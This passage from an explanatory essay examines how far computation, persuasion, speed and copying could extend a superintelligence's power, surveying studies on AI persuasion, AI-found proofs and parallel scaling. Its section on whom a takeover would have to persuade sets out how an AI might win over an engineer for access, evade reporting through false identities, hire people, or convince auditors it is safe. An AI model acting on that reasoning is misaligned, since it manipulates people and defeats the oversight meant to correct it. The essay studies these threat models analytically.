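$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2},$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that match those two standards. For 50 and 52 per cent, n is about 9,800. The sender doesn't need any theory of why the second version works.

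Testing many versions requires a stricter standard, because some will look good by luck. If 100 new versions are each compared with the original, the number of people needed per version rises to about 23,000. With 10,000 versions, it rises to about 37,000. The total number of people needed therefore grows only a little faster than the number of versions, and sending millions of messages costs little.

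The number of possible versions of a message can grow exponentially with the number of features the sender can vary. If there are twenty features with two options each, such as opening with a story or a statistic, there are more than a million combinations. Finding the best one could require testing them all if the features interact in complicated ways. But if their effects roughly add up, the sender can vary all twenty at random and measure each one's average effect with about 37,000 people in total. Even if finding the best message is intractable, a persuader needs only one that works better than the alternatives.

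This method depends on seeing results quickly, such as a reply or a donation. It is much less useful for plans whose results take years to appear, because the limits on long-range forecasting still apply.

### Regularities that a persuader can use

Psychologists have already documented many tendencies that a persuader can use. For example, people are more likely to believe a statement they have heard several times, and they tend to think well of those who flatter them. Neither tendency holds for everyone, but a persuader needs only a small average effect.

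People also tend to argue back less and change their minds more when they think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports this result from experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person and others to an AI. Many people regard an AI's opinions as fixed, so they see little point in trying to change them.

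A persuader can also learn from each response. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes an early algorithm that did this. Participants repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen, and some choices earned a reward. Before each choice, the algorithm decided which squares would give a reward, aiming to make people favour one of them. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't simply assign more to the square it was promoting.

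The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had done the task without an adversary. They then trained the algorithm against this network, because training it against real people would have taken too long. When they tested it on 157 new people, those people chose the target square 70 per cent of the time. The algorithm mainly worked by putting rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and using up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to see them.

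The algorithm did better against the imitation, which chose the target 76 per cent of the time. The imitation was therefore an imperfect model of people, but good enough to exploit. However, the algorithm controlled every reward the participants saw, which is more control than most persuaders have over someone's surroundings, and the participants had little reason to care which square they chose.

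### What makes chatbots persuasive

Language models can change people's opinions in ordinary conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people talked with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that opinions moved by about 10 points on average on a 100-point scale. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than single messages, depending on the model.

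Training a model specifically to persuade made it more persuasive than increasing its size did. Models that put more facts in their replies were also more persuasive, but tailoring arguments to a person's attitudes and demographics made little difference. So the models' persuasiveness did not depend on identifying each person's particular weaknesses.

By comparison, the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

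### AI against debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled and well-paid human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. The table shows how far opinions moved, compared with those of people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

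| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Three weeks' notice and about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 |
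| AI | Six models | Instructions to rely on information | About 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but their improvement afterwards was small enough to be due to chance.

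The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write each reply, which averaged 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers restricted it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut the number of factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims was closely correlated with persuasiveness. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

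At human speed, then, the AI was no better than the champions at choosing what to say, though a different strategy might have suited short messages better. Persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each extra claim added less. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about four points. If the trend continued, another four points would take more than 100 claims in a single conversation, and there is a limit to how much people can read.

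In another experiment, the AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. This shows that AI can affect what people do as well as what they say they believe, although the donations were very small.

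### Fading effects and covert persuasion

Most of the change in opinion wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an amount too small to detect. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, the researchers offered people from it a new bonus and found no remaining effect on donations.

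An AI that people use every day could renew its influence, perhaps without them noticing. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

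Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to keep reading an argument. But the covert chatbot had to wait for people to mention the policy, so its small effect could mean that hidden arguments are weak, that it had few chances to make them, or both. A chatbot that raised the subject itself might change opinion more, at a greater risk of discovery.

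### Getting people to listen

Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion has had little visible effect outside experiments. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, one campaign used AI chatbots to text with voters. Only 1.7 per cent of the voters it contacted replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 13 points, average opinion among all voters contacted would have moved by only about 0.2 points.

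This is good evidence that attention is scarce, but it isn't a clean test of persuasion. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns were using AI texting to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them. Some of Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of AI-generated advertisements and still did worse than the polls predicted, but polls can be wrong for many reasons, and this result only covers AI's use in advertising. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign propaganda campaigns that used its models, none of which reached many real people. The report is from 2024, before the models that beat the debaters existed.

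The cost of reaching people also limits how much money AI can save a campaign. Simon cites an estimate that, with this cost included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful, but it falls far short of giving a campaign unlimited influence.

### Dogs, bones and self-interest

Barak and Edelman doubt that social manipulation, one of the "superpowers" Bostrom lists for a superintelligence, would give it much of an advantage. They say anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone, or a child out of a toy, knows how little superior intelligence helps. When AI wrote at human speed, it did no better than the debaters, which gives this idea some support.

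But adults, unlike dogs, can follow arguments, and information changed their minds in the experiments. People also gained enormous power over dogs by feeding, training and breeding them, even though dogs win some disputes over bones. Breeders changed how dogs behave on average without predicting what any one dog would do. An AI could likewise use money, threats or control over what people see when arguments fail.

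Narayanan and Kapoor's sceptical prediction about AI persuasion covers only attempts to make people act against their own interests. They stress self-interest because participants in an experiment lose nothing by changing their opinions. On this view, the results with debaters and canvassers are weak evidence about whether an AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) comes closer to testing the prediction. Participants chose between two virtual investment funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of people who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points. It was just as influential when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers paid to steer people also succeeded, but significantly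 less often.

This result is evidence against the prediction, but it isn't decisive because the prediction concerns trained persuaders and much more serious sacrifices. The participants probably didn't realise they were acting against their interests. An AI that can mislead people about what is good for them has less need to talk them into a sacrifice.

### Warnings and counter-arguments

People can also resist persuasion if someone warns them. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), ChatGPT tried to correct an economic misconception held by each of 2,144 Americans. A short message saying that the AI was biased against the participant's party reduced the chatbot's influence by 28 per cent, and people who saw the message pushed back more. The chatbot was telling the truth, so such warnings can also protect false beliefs.

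*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a general warning before the conversation makes a chatbot less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that showing people the instructions that told the chatbot what position to argue for also made it less persuasive. Research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found no such effect from merely labelling a message as AI-generated. People seem to become more careful when they know what the AI is trying to do, although the disclosure in the investment experiment made no difference.

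Another AI can also argue the opposite case. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and arguing for the true side gave it no consistent advantage. But later corrections reversed the increase in belief, and instructing the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

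Counter-persuasion works best on public questions, where opponents can see the argument and have time to answer it. It offers less protection in a conversation nobody else knows about, or when someone acts immediately on what the AI tells them. It also requires AIs that will argue against the hostile one.

### Whom a takeover would have to persuade

To win the public's support, an AI would have to reach millions of people, renew its influence as it faded, and compete with other persuaders. A popular chatbot already has the reach that political campaigns lack, since hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. The eight-week experiment is the closest of the experiments to this situation, and its covert chatbot moved opinion by about one point. A shift of that size could decide a close election or delay a law restricting AI, but it would not by itself give an AI lasting control.

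In some takeover scenarios, the AI needs to influence only a few people, such as an engineer who gives it access to a protected computer or an official who approves its wider use. Knowing what works on average helps much less in these cases. If only one person can grant the access, a message that works on 52 per cent of people may still fail on that person, and a failed attempt could expose the AI.

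Averages become useful again if any of a large number of people would do. If each approach has a 1 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, 300 approaches have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance each time that the person reports the AI, and that the first report gets it shut down. Its chance of succeeding before anyone reports it is then

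$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.10} \approx 9 \text{ per cent},$$

however many people it can approach. Ordinary fraudsters can afford to fail thousands of times because a report seldom stops them. An AI that its developers monitor closely can't, but one that had escaped and was working through false identities might be able to. It could also hire people for tasks that look harmless, without persuading them of anything unusual.

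Hackenburg and colleagues mention the people who audit an AI's behaviour as another possible target. The AI would only have to convince auditors that it was safe, and would not need them to betray anyone. The participants' failure to notice false claims is worrying for audits, but auditors can take longer than 14 minutes and check claims against other evidence. Knowledge helped the participants only a little. AI beat human persuaders by 7.0 points among those who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more.

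## Scientific research when exact solutions are out of reach

Scientists often need the right answer about one particular protein or theorem, whereas a persuader can succeed by shifting an average. The general problems of predicting how a protein folds and finding a mathematical proof are both NP-hard, yet AI has made major advances in both. Whether AI can make similar advances in other sciences depends on what made the proteins and theorems it worked on easier than the general problems.

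### Folding a chain on a grid

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, often a few hundred of them. It folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. In the 1960s Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a typical protein has so many possible shapes that trying them all would take eons (American Scientist, 1998). If each amino acid after the first could point in three directions, a chain of 100 would have about $10^{47}$ shapes. Trying them all at ten trillion a second would take about $5 \times 10^{26}$ years, yet many proteins fold in less than a second.

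Researchers study this puzzle with simplified models. One model represents a protein as a string of 1s (amino acids that avoid water) and 0s (the rest). The string must lie on a square grid without crossing itself. A fold scores a point for each pair of 1s that are next to each other on the grid but not in the string, and the highest-scoring fold represents the protein's lowest-energy shape. Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues (1998) proved in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding* that finding this fold is NP-complete. A few months earlier, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton had proved the same for a three-dimensional grid.

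The proof by Crescenzi and colleagues encodes another NP-complete problem, finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. Each point becomes a bundle of long strips. The middle of each strip is mostly 1s, with a few 0s that form a code for that point. A fold scores well only if the strips lie side by side so that their 1s form a large square. The codes for two connected points match better than the codes for two unconnected ones, so a fold can reach the best possible score only if the bundles lie in the order of a valid route. Anyone who could always find the best fold could therefore solve the route problem.

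This theorem is about what happens as chains get longer. In the construction used for the proof, encoding a network of 20 points takes a chain of more than $10^{100}$ units, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A shorter encoding may exist, but we can't infer from this one how hard it is to fold a chain of 300 units.

### Why evolved proteins are easier

Evolution has probably selected proteins that fold quickly, since a chain that keeps getting stuck in the wrong shape is useless to an organism and may harm it. In these proteins, most steps that lower the energy also bring the chain closer to its final shape, so it can fold without trying the alternatives.

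Length matters too. *A Firefly-Inspired Method for Protein Structure Prediction in Lattice Models* cites an estimate of the worst-case folding time for a chain of n amino acids. With its uncertain constants set to 1, the estimate is roughly

$$t \approx e^{n^{2/3}} \text{ nanoseconds}.$$

That is about two seconds for 100 amino acids but about 900 years for 300. Long proteins usually avoid this delay because they consist of several shorter sections that fold more or less independently.

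Biologists also don't need proof that a fold has the lowest possible energy. *CPSP-tools*, a paper on software for studying grid models, points out that random search methods can never supply such proof. But biologists want to know which shape a protein actually takes, and natural folding doesn't guarantee the lowest energy either. Some proteins are probably more stable as the clumped fibres found in Alzheimer's disease than in their working shape.

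### What AlphaFold learned

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape with a neural network instead of searching through possible shapes for the one with the lowest energy. Its developers trained the network on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over five decades and deposited in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. To predict a new structure, the network also uses the sequences of related proteins from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together across species are probably close together when the protein folds. The network combines this evidence with patterns learned from known structures, and estimates how accurate each part of its prediction is.

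In 2020 the organisers of a contest tested AlphaFold 2 on proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published. For many of them, its predictions were about as accurate as the measurements. Memorisation can't explain this result, but most of the tested proteins had evolved. A protein designed to encode a hard route problem would have no relatives in other species and would look nothing like the training data, so there's no reason to expect AlphaFold to predict its shape correctly.

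AlphaFold's remaining errors mostly occur where the training data gives little guidance. AlphaFold 2 is less accurate for natural proteins with few known relatives, and it often misses the effect of a single mutation that stops a protein from folding. Many proteins contain stretches with no fixed shape, or switch between several shapes. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can predict how proteins bind to other molecules, but its developers reported that it sometimes predicts a fixed structure for stretches that have none. They also found that it predicted the closed shape of a protein called cereblon even when the molecule that closes it was absent.

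### Proofs that are easy to check and hard to find

In a fixed formal language, the question of whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is in NP, because a computer can quickly check that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. The question is also NP-hard. If the statement "this 3-SAT formula has a solution" is true, the solution serves as a short proof, and if it is false, no proof exists. A fast method for finding short proofs would therefore also solve 3-SAT.

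In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, quoted in Aaronson's 2017 survey, the logician Kurt Gödel described what a fast method for finding proofs would mean for mathematics. If a machine could search for a proof of length n in a number of steps proportional to n or $n^2$, a mathematician could set n so high that a failed search would leave no reason to think further about the problem. Under the hardness assumption, nobody can build this machine.

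AI has nevertheless proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations, including the Riemann hypothesis. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the hypothesis says that the number of primes up to n differs by not much more than $\sqrt{n}$ from what we would expect if each whole number x had an independent 1 in ln x chance of being prime.

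Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Written as a paper, it would fill about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Five days later, other Anthropic staff working with Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six checking programs accepted the shorter version in a five-hour run. If its lines average 40 characters, drawn from 100 possible symbols, the number of possible texts of that length has about six million digits, so there are far too many texts to search by brute force.

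Alpöge and Claude had good guidance in their work on the Riemann Hypothesis. Mathematicians had long ago proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in a simpler setting, and the new proof grew out of one of those arguments. According to Alpöge, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he saw how to combine two ideas that already worked together in a toy problem, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real one. He says Claude then supplied many of the decisive steps and "far outpaced me near the finish line". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) mentions one number theorist's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

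Claude settled the invariant subspace problem with much less human help. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every such operator maps some line through the origin into itself. The problem asks whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles, must likewise map some smaller closed subspace into itself, apart from the trivial one containing only zero. (The question is about separable spaces, the standard kind in physics.)

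Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) describes how two specialists announced a positive answer to the invariant subspace problem in 2013, then withdrew their paper after a gap was found. On 14 November 2026, an internal Claude model found that the answer is no, and Anthropic published its five-page proof on 2 December. Claude constructed an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace as the limit of operators on increasingly large finite blocks, using small disturbances to link copies of each block. Nine days before finding the proof, it had read a related construction in an October result by OpenAI on an easier version of the problem.

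### Structure, data and cheap checking

These problems all had structure that a general method can't rely on. Evolution had selected proteins that fold reliably, and mathematicians had spent decades building theories around the two conjectures. AI could also learn from many earlier answers, including the published literature on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Anthropic describes an earlier result in which Claude combined several published papers to raise the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6 per cent to 67.2 per cent.

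Quick checking helps because an AI can try many ideas and discard the ones that fail. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes a case where this probably mattered a great deal. The Jacobian conjecture was that any system of polynomial formulas that passes a certain test can be reversed by another such system. The counterexample that Alpöge obtained from an AI model in July 2026 is remarkably simple, but it was hard to find among an enormous number of possible formulas. Anyone can confirm such a counterexample with ordinary algebra once it is found.

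Automatic checking also lets people trust long AI-written proofs before anyone understands them. Aaronson expects that understanding the Riemann proof will take years. When that proof appeared, several AI results had needed to be retracted, but none that had a Lean certificate. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that experts had already vetted the statement as part of Lean's standard mathematical library. For the invariant subspace problem, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) found that the formal statement matches the original question, and three checking programs accepted the proof.

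Protein structure predictions cannot be checked as quickly as Lean checks mathematical proofs, because confirming a new structure can take weeks or months of laboratory work. AlphaFold succeeded because laboratories had already measured so many structures. A large enough set of known answers can therefore partly make up for slow checking.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, says the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (comment quoted by Mowshowitz). This is plausible within mathematics, but in other sciences AI's success also depends on how much each test costs and how many promising ideas there are to test.

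### The problems that nobody attempts

Solved problems are a biased sample because, as Aaronson has pointed out, people rarely attempt searches they expect to be hopeless. The hardest problems are therefore seldom recorded as failures. One of his examples is the search for a 10-megabyte program that reproduces most of Wikipedia in a reasonable time. Anyone could check a proposed program by running it, but nobody tries to find one by brute force.

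Mathematicians also favour questions they have some hope of answering. Aaronson, in *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, says they mostly care about questions that belong to an explanatory framework, and that these tend to be answerable. Fermat's Last Theorem looked isolated until mathematicians connected it to the theory of elliptic curves in the 1980s, and a proof followed about a decade later. Aaronson contrasts it with the Collatz conjecture, that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, always leads to 1. When he wrote, the conjecture had almost no connections to the rest of mathematics, and mathematicians had made very little progress on it.

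AI companies' announcements can add a further bias. Torres notes that in October 2026 OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt. We can't calculate a success rate from that number without knowing how many problems the model attempted.

The Riemann hypothesis is a partial answer to this worry. Yudkowsky says that after earlier results, people could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easier for it. But the Riemann hypothesis wasn't chosen as an example after AI had found it easy, because people had been naming it for decades as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035.

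However, the Riemann hypothesis became famous largely because so much of number theory depends on it, so it is the kind of well-connected question that Aaronson expects to be answerable. The proof is strong evidence that AI can solve well-connected problems that were too hard for people, but only weak evidence that it can solve isolated ones.

### Electrons that interact strongly

Some important scientific problems have no known structure and no easy way to check an answer. Ramez Naam used computational chemistry as an example when arguing against a sudden takeoff. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes his observation that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did when the field began in the 1950s, yet the field's calculations are still hard.

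A molecule's behaviour depends largely on the lowest-energy state of its electrons. To describe that state exactly, a chemist needs a number for every way of arranging the electrons among the available positions, called orbitals. With 18 electrons in 18 orbitals, half of them spinning each way, there are about 2.4 billion arrangements. With 54 electrons in 54 orbitals there are about $4 \times 10^{30}$.

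Chemists can often avoid this calculation. In most organic molecules, each electron responds mainly to the average effect of the others, and the steps needed for a standard approximation, density functional theory, grow roughly as the cube of the molecule's size. Branwen makes this point in reply to Naam, and it's a good reply for those molecules. But where electrons interact strongly, as in many metal compounds and some superconductors, many arrangements of the electrons can matter at once and the usual approximations become unreliable.

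In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that finding the lowest energy of interacting electrons is, in general, at least as hard as every problem in QMA. QMA is the quantum counterpart of NP, in which a quantum computer checks a proposed proof that can itself be a quantum state. It contains all of NP, so if no machine can solve NP-hard problems efficiently, none can solve the general electron problem efficiently.

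Checking an answer is also difficult. If a chemist proposes a state and can calculate its energy, this proves that the lowest energy is no higher, but a state with lower energy may still exist. Training data is scarce because exact answers are mostly limited to small systems or ones with special structure, and laboratories can measure real materials only after someone has made them. An AI therefore can't learn from a stock of reliable answers comparable to the Protein Data Bank.

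As with proteins, the worst case may matter less here than it seems, because if a material can't reach its lowest-energy state in a reasonable time, that state doesn't determine how the material behaves in the laboratory. Quantum computers could also efficiently simulate how electrons move from a given starting state, and could find the lowest-energy state when a chemist already has a good guess at it. But nobody has a general way to tell which strongly interacting materials are easy in this sense. For the others, researchers have to make the material and measure it, so progress depends on the speed of laboratory work.

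### Which research the assumption constrains

The hardness assumption mainly constrains research that needs an exact or provably best answer to a question the researcher can't change. Such answers include the precise lowest energy of an arbitrary metal compound, a guarantee that no better catalyst exists, and a short proof of a conjecture unconnected to any known theory. A superintelligence might answer some of these questions by finding structure that people have missed, but under the assumption it would have no method that always works.

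Much of science is flexible about which results it needs. A drug company can use a molecule that works without knowing whether it is the best possible one. Mathematicians who get stuck on one conjecture can prove a weaker one or move to another field. An AI doing research would have the same freedom, so the fact that a field's general problem is intractable is a poor reason to expect little progress there. The AI would have less freedom if its plan depended on one particular result, such as a new machine that has to meet a fixed specification.

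## What speed, copying and better methods add

An AI that can't avoid a hard problem could still try to overcome it by thinking faster, running more copies of itself or finding a better method. These options roughly match Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* (Chen, 2023) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

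Bostrom illustrates speed with a simulated human brain that runs a million times faster than a real one and does a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. How much such a mind could achieve depends on how the work required grows with the size of the problem.

### A million times more computation

The table shows how much larger a problem an AI can solve in the same time with a million times as much computation, whether from faster chips or more of them.

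| Steps the method needs | Gain in feasible size | If the old limit was 100 |
|---|---|---|
| $n^2$ | 1,000 times larger | 100,000 |
| $n^3$ | 100 times larger | 10,000 |
| $1.3^n$ | About 53 more variables | 153 |
| $2^n$ | About 20 more variables | 120 |

A better method can do far more for hard problems than extra computation can. If an AI replaces a method that takes $2^n$ steps with one that takes $1.3^n$, the new feasible size n′ satisfies $1.3^{n'} = 2^n$, so

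$$n' = n \, \frac{\log 2}{\log 1.3} \approx 2.6\,n.$$

The limit rises from 100 variables to about 264 on the same hardware. The old method would need about $10^{49}$ times as much computation to reach 264 variables. The hardness assumption allows improvements of this kind, such as Schöning's method for 3-SAT, but doesn't guarantee that any particular one exists.

Speed helps most with tractable work and with hard problems that have good heuristics. Reading every paper in a field takes time proportional to the number of papers, so a reader a million times faster gets through a million times as many in the same time. But people's replies and physical tests would take as long as before, which would seem extremely slow to that reader.

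### When copies cannot replace speed

A million copies of an AI provide a million times the computation, but they finish a job a million times faster only if they can divide it evenly. Exhaustive search can be divided this way because each copy can try its own share of the combinations. Even so, a million copies can handle only about 20 more variables in the same time, because each added yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations. Other jobs can't be fully divided because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

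Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the best possible speedup. If a fraction p of the work can be divided among s workers and the rest must be done in sequence, the speedup is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

If 95 per cent of a task can be divided among copies, adding copies can make it at most 20 times faster, and if half can be divided, at most twice as fast. Even if only a millionth of the task has to be done in sequence, a million copies are just half a million times faster than one.

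Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested this on teams of one to five AI agents. Each team had to complete 20 programming subtasks, and the researchers varied how many depended on one another. With 18 independent subtasks, Amdahl's law limits five agents to 3.6 times the speed of one. With 16 interdependent subtasks, the limit is 1.2 times. The teams gained most on the first kind of job and almost nothing on the second. Two of the three models tested also fell short of the limit on the most divisible jobs, even though the researchers had assigned the subtasks in advance. Teams that had to divide up the work themselves ran into further problems, such as conflicting changes and time spent on messages.

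Some tractable problems may be sequential by nature. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) compares many easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard one. The total work may be the same, but in the hard puzzle each number depends on others, so extra solvers hardly help. Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems in P have no fast parallel method, although, like P ≠ NP, this is unproved. Predicting the paths of many colliding balls is probably one such problem, because an arrangement of billiard balls can act as a computer, and getting its exact output generally means following it step by step. As with NP-hardness, this applies to the general problem, and particular cases or the search for an approximate answer may be easy to divide.

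A fast mind doesn't have this difficulty. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact online. A person working ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner. A fast mind can do a team's work by taking each member's job in turn, but a team can't always match a fast mind. Teams often bring more varied knowledge, although a fast mind could also try several approaches.

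Amdahl's law assumes the job stays the same size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts it with Gustafson's law, which describes using extra workers to do more jobs in the same time. Copies are well suited to this because they can examine thousands of programs for flaws or talk to millions of people with little need to wait for one another.

### Whether quality is a separate form

Barak and Edelman compare speed superintelligence to a faster processor and collective superintelligence to many processors in parallel. They call quality superintelligence "not well defined" and suppose it would emerge once speed and parallelism passed some threshold.

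Barak and Edelman base this on universality, which means that any computer above a fairly low threshold can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory. Past the threshold, a system's total resources matter more than how sophisticated each part is. They think something similar happened to humans, who used language, printing and the internet to combine their abilities. The scientific revolution transformed the world without any change in people's brains. On this account, Newton got further than Archimedes because he had more earlier work to build on, not because he was cleverer.

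lazygraduatestudent, the complexity theorist who debated Branwen, made a bolder claim. People can be taught to search through every possible strategy or proof, while chimpanzees can't, so people may already have crossed the last threshold that matters. This is why the theorist pictured a superintelligence as a very fast human. As evidence, the theorist suggested that a decent mathematics student could understand any known proof after enough work, including those written by geniuses.

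Branwen replied that universality is too easy to achieve to be informative. A chimpanzee could perhaps follow the rules of a universal computer, but it would never calculate anything important unless someone set the computer up for it. *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes an imaginary ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years, which might eventually work out what human civilisation is doing. No such ant will ever exist, and the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than the ant. People are also short of time and memory, and Branwen doubted that a notepad could substitute for another hundred billion neurons.

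Branwen is right for practical purposes, as a rough calculation shows. According to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, needs between 100 billion and 600 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token (a word or piece of a word). A person doing one operation a second, nonstop, would take between 3,000 and 19,000 years to work out a single token. Universality means that the person would eventually finish, but it gives no reason to think that people could keep up with an AI or understand its plans in time to stop them.

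The theorist's argument is better evidence that people can learn what an AI has discovered, because following an explanation is usually much easier than finding it. Following one can still be slow, as it might be with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Complexity theory also suggests a more precise definition of quality. One mind is better than another at a task if it needs fewer steps to do the task equally well. By this measure, finding the $1.3^n$ method is an improvement in quality, and no realistic amount of speed could replace it. AI won at AtCoder because of quality in this sense, while its lead over champion debaters came from speed. The definition only works for one task at a time, though, and a mind that is better at one task may be worse at another.

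Barak and Edelman's point about Newton also counts against their optimism about AI. If people owe most of their power to their numbers, communication and accumulated knowledge, AIs could become powerful in the same way without any of them being smarter than a person.

### How many copies could run

It takes many years to train a skilled person, and the training has to start again with the next one. An AI developer pays for training once and can then copy the result onto any suitable computer. If training took C operations and each copy needs r operations a second, the computation used for training would be enough to run

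$$N = \frac{C}{rT}$$

copies for T seconds each.

Holden Karnofsky used this reasoning in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumed that the first AI able to do roughly any intellectual work a person can do would take $10^{30}$ operations to train and $10^{14}$ operations per second to run. The amount of computation used in training would then be enough to run one copy for $10^{16}$ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year.

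Both inputs were guesses that Karnofsky adapted from a report on how much computation human-level AI might need. The number of copies depends on the ratio between them. If training took a thousandth as much computation and each copy still took the same amount to run, the computation used for training would be enough to run only about 300,000 copies. A developer could still run more on other computers.

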